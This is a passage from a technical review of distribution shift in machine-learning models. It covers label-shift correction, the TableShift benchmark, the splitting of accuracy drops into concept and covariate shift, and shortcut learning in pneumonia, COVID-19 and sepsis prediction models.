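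Calibrating once is not enough, since González and colleagues note that a classifier generally cannot be calibrated for two samples with different prevalences.

### Prevalence in medical use

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task and tested it on image sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Recalibrating with the new prevalence solved this problem, but temperature scaling did not. On the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibrating with the new prevalence reduced the error rate by 25% on average. Cut-offs tuned on the development data did not suit the new frequencies. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets,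 only one mentioned recalibration.

The benefit persisted when Godau and colleagues deliberately made the prevalences slightly wrong. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that the prevalences can be estimated reliably from data. However, the 2023 experiments created each shift by selecting images from a single collection, which kept P(X|Y) fixed, so they show that the correction works when its main assumption is true.

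A competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can follow chronic acid reflux, shows how much prevalence matters for a rare disease. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 11 teams, with the cut-off set so that each model found 90% of the abnormal images. On the full test set, where 12% of images were abnormal, 32% of the best model's positive results were correct. When the organisers resampled the images to the ratio they expected in routine check-ups, one abnormal image per 100 normal ones, this fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every correct one. The odds formula predicts 3.3%. The model's AUROC of 0.92 on the full test set does not show how common these false alarms would be.

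The same arithmetic applies to a model that recommends biopsies for thyroid nodules. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calculates that 95% of the model's recommendations would be right if 70% of nodules were malignant, but only 29% would be right if 5% were malignant. According to the study, these figures do not establish how the model would perform on a different mix of cases.

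### When the disease looks different too

Where a disease is rarer, the cases are often milder, and the people without it may differ as well. Suppose the diagnostic test detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. At the clinic, 80% of cases are severe, so the test's overall sensitivity is 90%. In the screening programme, only 20% are severe, so sensitivity falls to 75%. Suppose also that people in the screening programme have fewer other illnesses that can cause false positives, so the false-positive rate is 5% instead of 10%.

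If 5% of them have the disease, the share of positive results is now

0.05 × 75% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.5%

The confusion-matrix method, which still uses the clinic's error rates, estimates the prevalence as (0.085 − 0.1)/0.8 = −1.9%. Rounded up to zero, this estimate implies that nobody is ill. Knowing the true prevalence would only partly help. The odds correction would still put the probability of illness after a positive result at 32%, when the true figure is 44%, and the test would miss 25% of cases, compared with 10% at the clinic.

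Severity is a hidden cause of the test result in this example, and the Barrett's competition provides evidence that it matters in practice. Every team's model detected the more advanced cancers, but most missed very subtle ones. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives COVID-19 as another case. The share of positive tests changed during the epidemic, but so did treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

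*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a benchmark on pneumonia in children that is harder to interpret. Using the prevalence in the test data to set the cut-off raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.787 to 0.863. The best possible cut-off, chosen with the test labels, reached 0.870. This shows that outside knowledge of prevalence can be valuable. But a pure label shift would not move the best cut-off for balanced accuracy, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. The images within each class had probably changed too, unless the original cut-off had been chosen for some other measure.

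Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training inputs by the estimated change in each class's frequency, then comparing them with the new inputs. If P(X|Y) is fixed, the two should match. The comparison reveals little when the input is a test with only two results, because any share of positives between 10% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence. With images or many measurements, it can reveal a change such as an excess of mild cases.

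The choice of estimator offers limited protection. González and colleagues found that many methods that handle pure label shift do not handle other shifts, and no method they tested handled them all. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a label-shift correction performed poorly on one of the medical models tested and was sensitive to its assumptions.

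### A benchmark for approximate label shift

Garg and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is only roughly true. In relaxed label shift, as they call it, P(Y) can change by any amount while P(X|Y) changes modestly, for example because photographs come from a new source. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables that already contained several domains, and varied the class frequencies in the new domain to make 560 pairs of training and deployment distributions. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 methods for adapting a model with unlabelled data from the new domain.

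Many of these methods beat standard training when class frequencies stayed the same, but when the frequencies changed severely, all but one of the methods tested on images tended to do worse than standard training. One likely reason is that several of them try to make the two domains look alike, which is a mistake if the only difference is that one domain contains more of some class, such as cats.

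Two simple corrections helped. The first balanced the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the new data. The second adjusted the final predictions for the estimated class frequencies. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same. However, adjusting the predictions slightly harmed a few methods when the frequencies had barely moved. For text, standard training with adjusted predictions and no other adaptation did best overall.

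So the correction can be useful even when P(X|Y) is not exactly fixed. But the changes in frequency were artificial and unrelated to changes in P(X|Y). In a hospital, both may change together, for example when a disease becomes rarer and its cases become milder.

### Label frequency in tabular data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, studied differences in outcome frequency that already existed in real records. Their benchmark, TableShift, has 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows how often the outcome was positive in each domain and the shift gap of a well-tuned standard model (XGBoost or LightGBM, which combine many decision trees).

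| Task | What differs between domains | Positive, in-domain | Positive, out-of-domain | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in a tutoring program | School | 69.5% | 43.7% | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside risk estimate | 25.5% | 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 22.4% | 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of college | 12.7% | 31.1% | 11.2 |
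| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance | 8.5% | 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 1.2% | 7.5% | 6.1 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 41.6% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 12.7% | 17.4% | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 40.2% | 58.4% | 4.4 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance | 39.8% | 45.6% | 3.4 |
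| Voting | Region | 80.4% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | Region | 19.1% | 22.0% | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 3.4% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Income | Region | 32.1% | 39.8% | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods: three tree-based models, a basic neural network, five neural networks designed for tables, two methods that train for the worst case among similar distributions or domains, two designed for changes in label frequency, and six designed to generalise to new domains. No method consistently beat the tree-based models. The methods designed for robustness sometimes had smaller shift gaps, but mainly because their in-domain accuracy was lower.

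Tasks with a larger change in label frequency tended to have a larger shift gap. The correlation between the gap and the squared change in frequency was about 0.7. For XGBoost's published accuracies, in-domain accuracy and the change in frequency together explain about 77% of the variance in out-of-domain accuracy between tasks. Gardner and colleagues report 99% for the same regression, which is misleadingly high. The XGBoost regression reaches 99% only if one measures variation from zero instead of from the average, as software often does for a regression without an intercept.

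### Did label shift cause the gaps?

P(Y) can change without a label shift, as the loan task shows. The benchmark divides borrowers into two domains by an outside company's risk estimate, which is also one of the recorded features. If the model receives that estimate as an input, P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, so this is a covariate shift. The share of positive labels still more than doubles in the new domain because its borrowers have different risk estimates.

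The largest gap in the table, LightGBM's on the tutoring task, cannot be mainly due to label shift. The model's in-domain accuracy was 93.6%, and if P(X|Y) had stayed fixed, its sensitivity and specificity would have too. In the worst case consistent with that accuracy, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79%, accuracy at the new schools would still be 88%. Label shift alone could therefore explain a drop of at most about 5 points, but accuracy fell by 34.5. For health insurance, the same calculation gives a maximum drop of 36 points, so label shift could account for the whole gap there.

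For some tasks, the association follows from simple arithmetic. On the blood-lead task, all 12 methods tested had an accuracy of 97.1% in-domain and 92.0% out-of-domain, the same as predicting "no" for every child. With that constant prediction, the accuracy gap equals the change in label frequency, regardless of any change in P(X|Y). Many of the sepsis and loan models show the same pattern.

The choice of tasks may also have strengthened the correlation. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a clear shift gap, and where several ways of dividing the data seemed reasonable, they chose the one with the largest gap. These choices left out cases where label frequency changed a lot but accuracy did not.

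Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift, but those measures are much cruder. The concept-shift measure compares a neural network's internal signals in the two domains without using the outcomes, so it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if the distribution of inputs stays the same. They also say that their measures cannot show which kind of shift caused a gap.

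The failure of the two label-frequency methods is also inconclusive, because both prepare the model for unfavourable frequencies during training without any information about the new domain. A more direct test would estimate the new frequency from unlabelled cases, correct the predictions and measure how much of the gap remained. TableShift's rules exclude this test because they allow no data from the new domain.

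## How often does the relation between inputs and outcome change?

Gardner and colleagues could not say which kind of shift caused each gap in TableShift, because that requires outcome data from both domains. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used such data to split a drop in accuracy into a part due to a change in P(X) and a part due to a change in P(Y|X), or concept shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to hundreds of pairs of domains, mostly US states, and found that concept shift caused most of the large drops.

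### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and its only input is whether they work in an office or on a farm. The numbers are invented.

| | Share of people, training | Share of people, deployment | Error rate, training | Error rate, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 80% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Farm | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 29%. Part of the rise comes from the larger number of farm workers, whose incomes are harder to predict, and part from the higher error rate within each group. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues measure both sets of error rates on the same mix of people. They call this mix the shared distribution, and it gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains:

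shared(x) is proportional to P_train(x) · P_dep(x) / (P_train(x) + P_dep(x))

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both groups, so the shared distribution is half office workers and half farm workers. The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out cases from each domain. This gives 12% and 29%.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the inputs which domain a case comes from. With equally many cases from each domain, it gives an office worker a 20% probability of coming from the deployment domain, and a farm worker 80%.
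3. Weight each training-domain case by this probability, and each deployment case by one minus it. Both samples then have the shared mix.
4. Measure the average error again in the weighted samples. This gives 15% with the training outcomes and 27.5% with the deployment outcomes.
5. Subtract each number from the next in the series 12, 15, 27.5, 29.

The first difference, 3 points, comes from inputs that were already in the training data but are harder than average. The second, 12.5 points, comes from the change in P(Y|X), and the third, 1.5 points, comes from inputs that are rarer in training than in deployment. Concept shift therefore accounts for 12.5 of the 17 points, or 74%. This method doesn't require estimating P(X) or P(Y|X) directly, which would be difficult with many inputs.

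Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data with shifts they had created. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. In one test they left education out of the data, trained a model in West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. That made education a hidden cause with a different distribution in each state. In two other tests they changed only the ages of the people in the training data. The table gives the parts of each drop in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

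| Test | Harder but familiar inputs | Concept shift | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education missing | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |

The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and a different fix worked for each. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, matching the original model's accuracy in West Virginia. When the training data had contained only young people, collecting new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data had included a few older people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

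### What the split cannot show

Suppose the deployment domain also has fishers, but the training domain has none. Fishers' incomes may follow a different pattern from everyone else's, or the pattern may differ between the two places, but there are no data on fishers in the training domain. The shared distribution gives fishers no weight, so the split attributes all the model's errors on them to a change in inputs. The split can therefore understate concept shift when the domains overlap little, and Cai and colleagues say it is invalid when the domains do not overlap at all.

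Overlap tends to shrink as the number of columns grows, because the second classifier can then separate the domains more easily. The few people it cannot clearly assign to either domain get most of the weight, and they may be unusual. If the classifier is poor, the weighted samples may still differ in their inputs, and the method then counts the effect of that difference as concept shift.

The split also measures how much one model's performance drops, not how much P(Y|X) changes. If a change corrects as many of the model's predictions as it makes wrong, its part is zero. A large part for concept shift could come from a hidden cause, a new mechanism or a label shift.

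The amount of concept shift measured also depends on how the inputs are represented. Cai and colleagues applied the method to the satellite images from WILDS, using a neural network's internal features in place of the pixels. For a standard network, concept shift accounted for none of the 7.4-point drop (−0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.4). For a network trained to make its features look alike in both periods, the part due to inputs fell to 1.7 points, as intended, but concept shift accounted for 5.3 points, and the total drop was almost the same. The training had given similar features to images from the two periods that needed different labels.

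### Concept shift between states and cities

Liu and colleagues used five tabular datasets. Three came from the US census bureau's yearly survey and were used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult has moved house in the past year, and whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. The other two concerned the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. The team trained 22 kinds of model with up to 200 settings each, more than 86,000 configurations in all. They then split the accuracy drop of the best XGBoost model for each pair of domains.

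These are the pairs that they describe in most detail. R² is for the line between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy across configurations.

| Task | Training → deployment | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
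| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues chose these examples to cover a range of shifts, so the examples do not show how common each kind is. Their main result on frequency is that, among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of them and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

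It is unclear how many pairs these percentages are based on. The main text says that 169 pairs had drops of more than 8 points, but according to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs in the main settings. The percentages cannot come from 169 pairs, because 147 of 169 is 87.0% and 148 of 169 is 87.6%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47 pairs. The introduction instead says that concept shift was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs, and the lecture slides *Week 2* (2025) still repeat the 80% figure.

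The appendix also lists counts for each of the study's 22 settings, using a lower threshold of 5 points. They add up to 280 of 350 pairs, or exactly 80%, which may be the source of the introduction's figure. The next table groups these counts by task. It leaves out accident models trained in California, for which the paper lists 31 large drops among only 13 states.

| Task | Domains | Pairs | Drop above 5 points | Concept shift caused most of the drop |
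|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | States | 200 | 69 | 67 |
| Moving house | States | 200 | 99 | 84 |
| Public insurance | States | 200 | 115 | 104 |
| Accident severity | States | 39 | 25 | 12 |
| Taxi ride | Cities | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Public insurance | Years | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Income | Constructed age groups | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the three census tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in 283 of the 600 comparisons between states. Concept shift was the main cause of 255 of these large drops. That is 90% of the large drops, but about 43% of all the comparisons. The 90% does not carry over to every task, because concept shift was the main cause about half the time in the accident data and never in the comparisons between years.

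The 600 pairs also provide less evidence than 600 independent pairs would, because they come from only twelve combinations of task and training state, and an unusual place such as Puerto Rico can appear in all twelve. The share of a drop due to concept shift is also uncertain when the drop is near the threshold. If the standard error is about one point, as in the Maryland test, that share is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points for a 5-point drop. A 2025 revision of the study covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of domains, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, so its totals are not comparable with those from 2023.

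Older tabular benchmarks contain much less concept shift. Liu and colleagues took five that divide people by sex and race, trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. Its error rate was close to that of the best model trained on the smallest group, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcome was similar in both groups. Researchers who tested their methods only on such data would have had little chance to see them fail under concept shift.

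Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out many of the factors that affect the outcome. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to name the object in it, but a row of census data does not contain everything that determines someone's income. *Week 2* gives the example of a one-bedroom flat, which rents for an average of $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so the same description of a flat would need a different prediction in each city. The taxi result fits this explanation, since the model's inputs included the place and time of each ride but not the traffic.

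### When in-domain accuracy is a poor guide

The income task gives the clearest contrast between the two kinds of shift. For the constructed shift, Liu and colleagues used only Californians. About 80% of the training data came from people aged 25 or under, and they reversed the proportions in the test data. Because they selected people by age, which is one of the model's inputs, P(Y|X) stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the method correctly attributed none of the drop to concept shift. The drop between California and Puerto Rico was similar, at 10.3 points, but 89% of it came from concept shift.

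In-domain accuracy explained 84% of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy for the constructed shift, but only 19% for Puerto Rico. A developer who followed Miller and colleagues' advice and picked the model with the highest in-domain accuracy would have chosen well for older Californians but could easily have chosen badly for Puerto Rico.

When P(Y|X) changes, a model that fits the old relation more closely does not necessarily fit the new one better. In the census data, 58.9% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans earn less than $50,000. Predicting that everyone earns less than that therefore works poorly in California, but in Puerto Rico it beats the XGBoost model by 18 points.

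The line fitted well for the two shifts that were mainly in the inputs and worse for the other six. But R² did not fall steadily as the share of concept shift rose. The taxi drop was entirely due to concept shift, yet its R² was 0.511, compared with 0.038 for accidents, where the share was 60%.

The ranking of methods also changed between pairs. Models built from many decision trees were among the most accurate out of domain in six of the seven main settings, but they lost as much accuracy as other models. Methods that correct for unequal group sizes or for unfairness did about as well as the XGBoost model they were built on. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst loss over a range of distributions near the training data, gave erratic results. In a later analysis of 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*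 found that the type of model mattered more than the range of distributions. The worst cases that DRO prepared for did not resemble the real states.

### A missing column for Puerto Rico

To find where the relation differed, Liu and colleagues trained one model on Californians and another on Puerto Ricans, both weighted to the shared distribution. They used a small decision tree to identify the people for whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the team added a column from the census survey for how well each person speaks English.

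| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original columns | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English ability | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

These accuracies come from the paper's first version. The conference version gives slightly different accuracies but the same two drops. Out-of-domain accuracy improved for all 22 methods.

The new model was still trained only on Californians. If people with the same education, job and English ability had very different chances of a high income in Puerto Rico than in California, adding English ability to the training data should not have closed most of the gap. The result is what one would expect if English ability were a hidden cause and poor English were more common in Puerto Rico. On this account, education, work and language together determine income in roughly the same way in both places.

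The column raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so a developer who chose columns by their effect on in-domain accuracy would have left it out.

However, English ability may not be the actual cause. Speaking little English is an obstacle in Los Angeles but much less of one in San Juan, where most people speak Spanish. The model may have learned that poor English goes with low pay in California, and then correctly predicted low pay for Puerto Ricans who earn little for another reason, such as lower local wages. In that case, the English-ability column mainly indicates that a person lives in Puerto Rico, and the relation between English ability and income has changed. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The repaired model is still almost 10 points less accurate than simply predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

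Label shift alone, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The fall in the share of high earners from 41.1% to 10.6% could have lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points, and only if the model had identified every high earner in California. The actual drop was larger, so the people within each income group must also differ.

Adding the same English-ability column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, although Liu and colleagues attribute 65% of the 9.9-point drop there to concept shift. The missing variable in that state must be something else. The researchers call the case study a heuristic illustration.

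They also tried adding a few labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the 20,000 from California. With five kinds of model, accuracy improved more when they added 250 people from the group on which the two models had disagreed most than when they added 250 people chosen at random. Tests with 100, 200 and 300 people gave similar results. Random sampling in Puerto Rico yields many people whose low income the Californian model already predicts correctly, which may be why it helped less. But the team needed labelled data from Puerto Rico to find the group, and used 4,000 people for this. A developer with that many labelled cases could train on all of them, so choosing cases from the group would be most useful where a small first sample is enough to find it.

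### Changes that an extra column would not fix

English ability could help because it varies among Californians, so a model can learn its effect from them. But before a new law or a new kind of promotion takes effect, a column for it has the same value in every row, so a model can't learn its effect. If the change alters outcomes for people who are otherwise the same, estimating by how much requires data from after the change or from somewhere that already had it.

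Eligibility rules for public insurance are a plausible example. In 2018, the year the data cover, Louisiana offered Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to most poor adults. Nebraska did not do so until 2020. A model trained in Nebraska would learn that many poor adults have no public insurance, and would be wrong about similar people in Louisiana. The counts for other states fit this explanation. Models trained in Nebraska, Florida and Texas, which had not widened eligibility by 2018, lost more than 5 points in 39, 29 and 34 of the 50 other places respectively. A model trained in Indiana, which had widened it, lost that much in only 13.

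Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one of their results counts against it. California widened eligibility in 2014. They trained a model on Californian data from 2010 and tested it on data from 2014, 2017 and 2021. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in two of those years, and a change in inputs caused most of the drop both times. So there is suggestive evidence that the mechanism differs between states, but only weak evidence that it changes over time.

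The tests on 2021 also provide a little evidence about the pandemic. In New York, as in California, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in two of the three test years, mainly because the inputs changed. So in 2021, either accuracy fell by no more than 5 points or changes in the inputs caused most of the fall. The pandemic does not seem to have greatly changed which people on low incomes had public insurance, given their recorded characteristics. This is little evidence about shopping or travel, where behaviour may have changed much more. New treatments are another likely source of mechanism change, but all five datasets concern the economy or transport, so the study provides no estimate for medicine.

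A case from online retail comes closer to a documented change. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American company that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its models used 368 features from each customer's first 30 days and learned from customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company, whose discounts had never exceeded 20%, launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. For customers who joined from October 2013 to February 2014, the AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost.

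In a model trained on customers from before the promotion, larger email discounts were associated with leaving, while in a model trained on later customers they were associated with staying. This reversal may make it seem that the promotion changed how people responded to discounts.

Other explanations are possible, though. The promotion may have attracted different customers, and a map of the two groups' features showed little overlap, so there were few similar customers on whom to compare P(Y|X). The discounts had also changed. Three items for the price of one is a 67% discount, far outside the range in the first model's training data. The case is good evidence that a business decision can make a model's predictions worse, but only moderate evidence that the same customers would have responded differently to the same discount.

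The company could also have contributed by using the model's predictions to decide how to retain customers. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 customers a 60% probability of leaving. The company sends each of them a voucher, which persuades half of those who would have left to stay. Only 30 leave, so the prediction looks twice as high as it should have been, although it was right about what would have happened without the voucher. If the company then retrains the model on these records without noting who received a voucher, the model will rate similar customers as low-risk. The company will stop sending them vouchers, and the number leaving will return to 60 in 100.

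Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. People can also respond to a model directly, as the loan applicants did when they bought Oxford shoes. The argument that predictions can change outcomes is sound, but the retail case does not show how large the effect was, because the promotion overlapped with the use of the model. To measure the effect, the company would have had to ignore the predictions for a random group of customers and compare the share who left with the share among other customers.

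## What do failures in hospitals show?

The best evidence in medicine comes from tests of models at hospitals that did not supply the training data. The results range from a large loss of accuracy to almost none. It is often hard to tell what kind of shift caused a loss, because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how they label the same disease.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

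In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUROC of three networks on new images.

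| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop in performance.

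The difference in prevalence cannot explain these losses, because it does not affect AUROC. The losses arose partly because the NIH images were harder to classify. The Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell by 0.085 when it was tested on NIH images, but it was only 0.033 below that of the NIH's own network there. On the Mount Sinai images, the NIH network scored 0.107 below Mount Sinai's own network.

The third network scored 0.931 on the combined test set, although it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In about three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares in the combined set, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. A network that can identify the hospital can rank all of these pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUROC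 of 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell the inpatient wards from the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could still use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

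To test whether networks use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each containing 10,000 patients from every hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each hospital differed between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
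| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, and so of a concept shift, because the link between a hospital's marks and pneumonia did not hold in Indiana. The size of the harm is uncertain because the Indiana results have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, 0.645 to 0.819 with equal prevalence and 0.552 to 0.730 in the first row.

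The cause of the failure is less certain for the original data. The third network's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, mostly because its score was inflated on images from the hospitals it was trained on. It still did better in Indiana than either of the other two networks. The hospitals also differed in their labels and patients. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Most of its images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess which factors mattered.

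### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 took all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any visible difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

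They also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks did well on new Spanish images but poorly on the first dataset. In the Spanish data, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive images from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Model complexity did not seem to explain it, since simpler models had just as large a gap. The label might also have meant something different in the two datasets, because published images tend to show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and the positive cases included patients whose lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

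They looked for the shortcuts in three ways:

- **Heat maps** often highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, arrows and the edges of the image.
- **Altered images** came from a second kind of network, which learned to make negative images look positive and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders.
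- **Manual edits** tested individual features. Swapping the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the odds.

The edits are the strongest evidence because they show the effect of changing one feature. Heat maps alone would be weak evidence, as Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed. Together, the results are better evidence of shortcut learning than those in most of the other hospital cases.

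However, a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Suppose every hospital X-rays 80% of its COVID-19 patients in bed, but 20% of its other patients. A model that recognises only whether the patient was in bed would have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% at every hospital, so external tests would show no drop in performance. On a ward where everyone is in bed, it would classify every patient as positive.

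DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positive and negative images showed the same difference in positioning. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

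Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that detects the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and yet miss patients who still need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found only 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

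*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for this first version from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites come from one study by Lyons and colleagues, in which the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of stays at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in less than 5% at the two with the highest.

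Pure label shift cannot explain this pattern, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The study used a single definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection.

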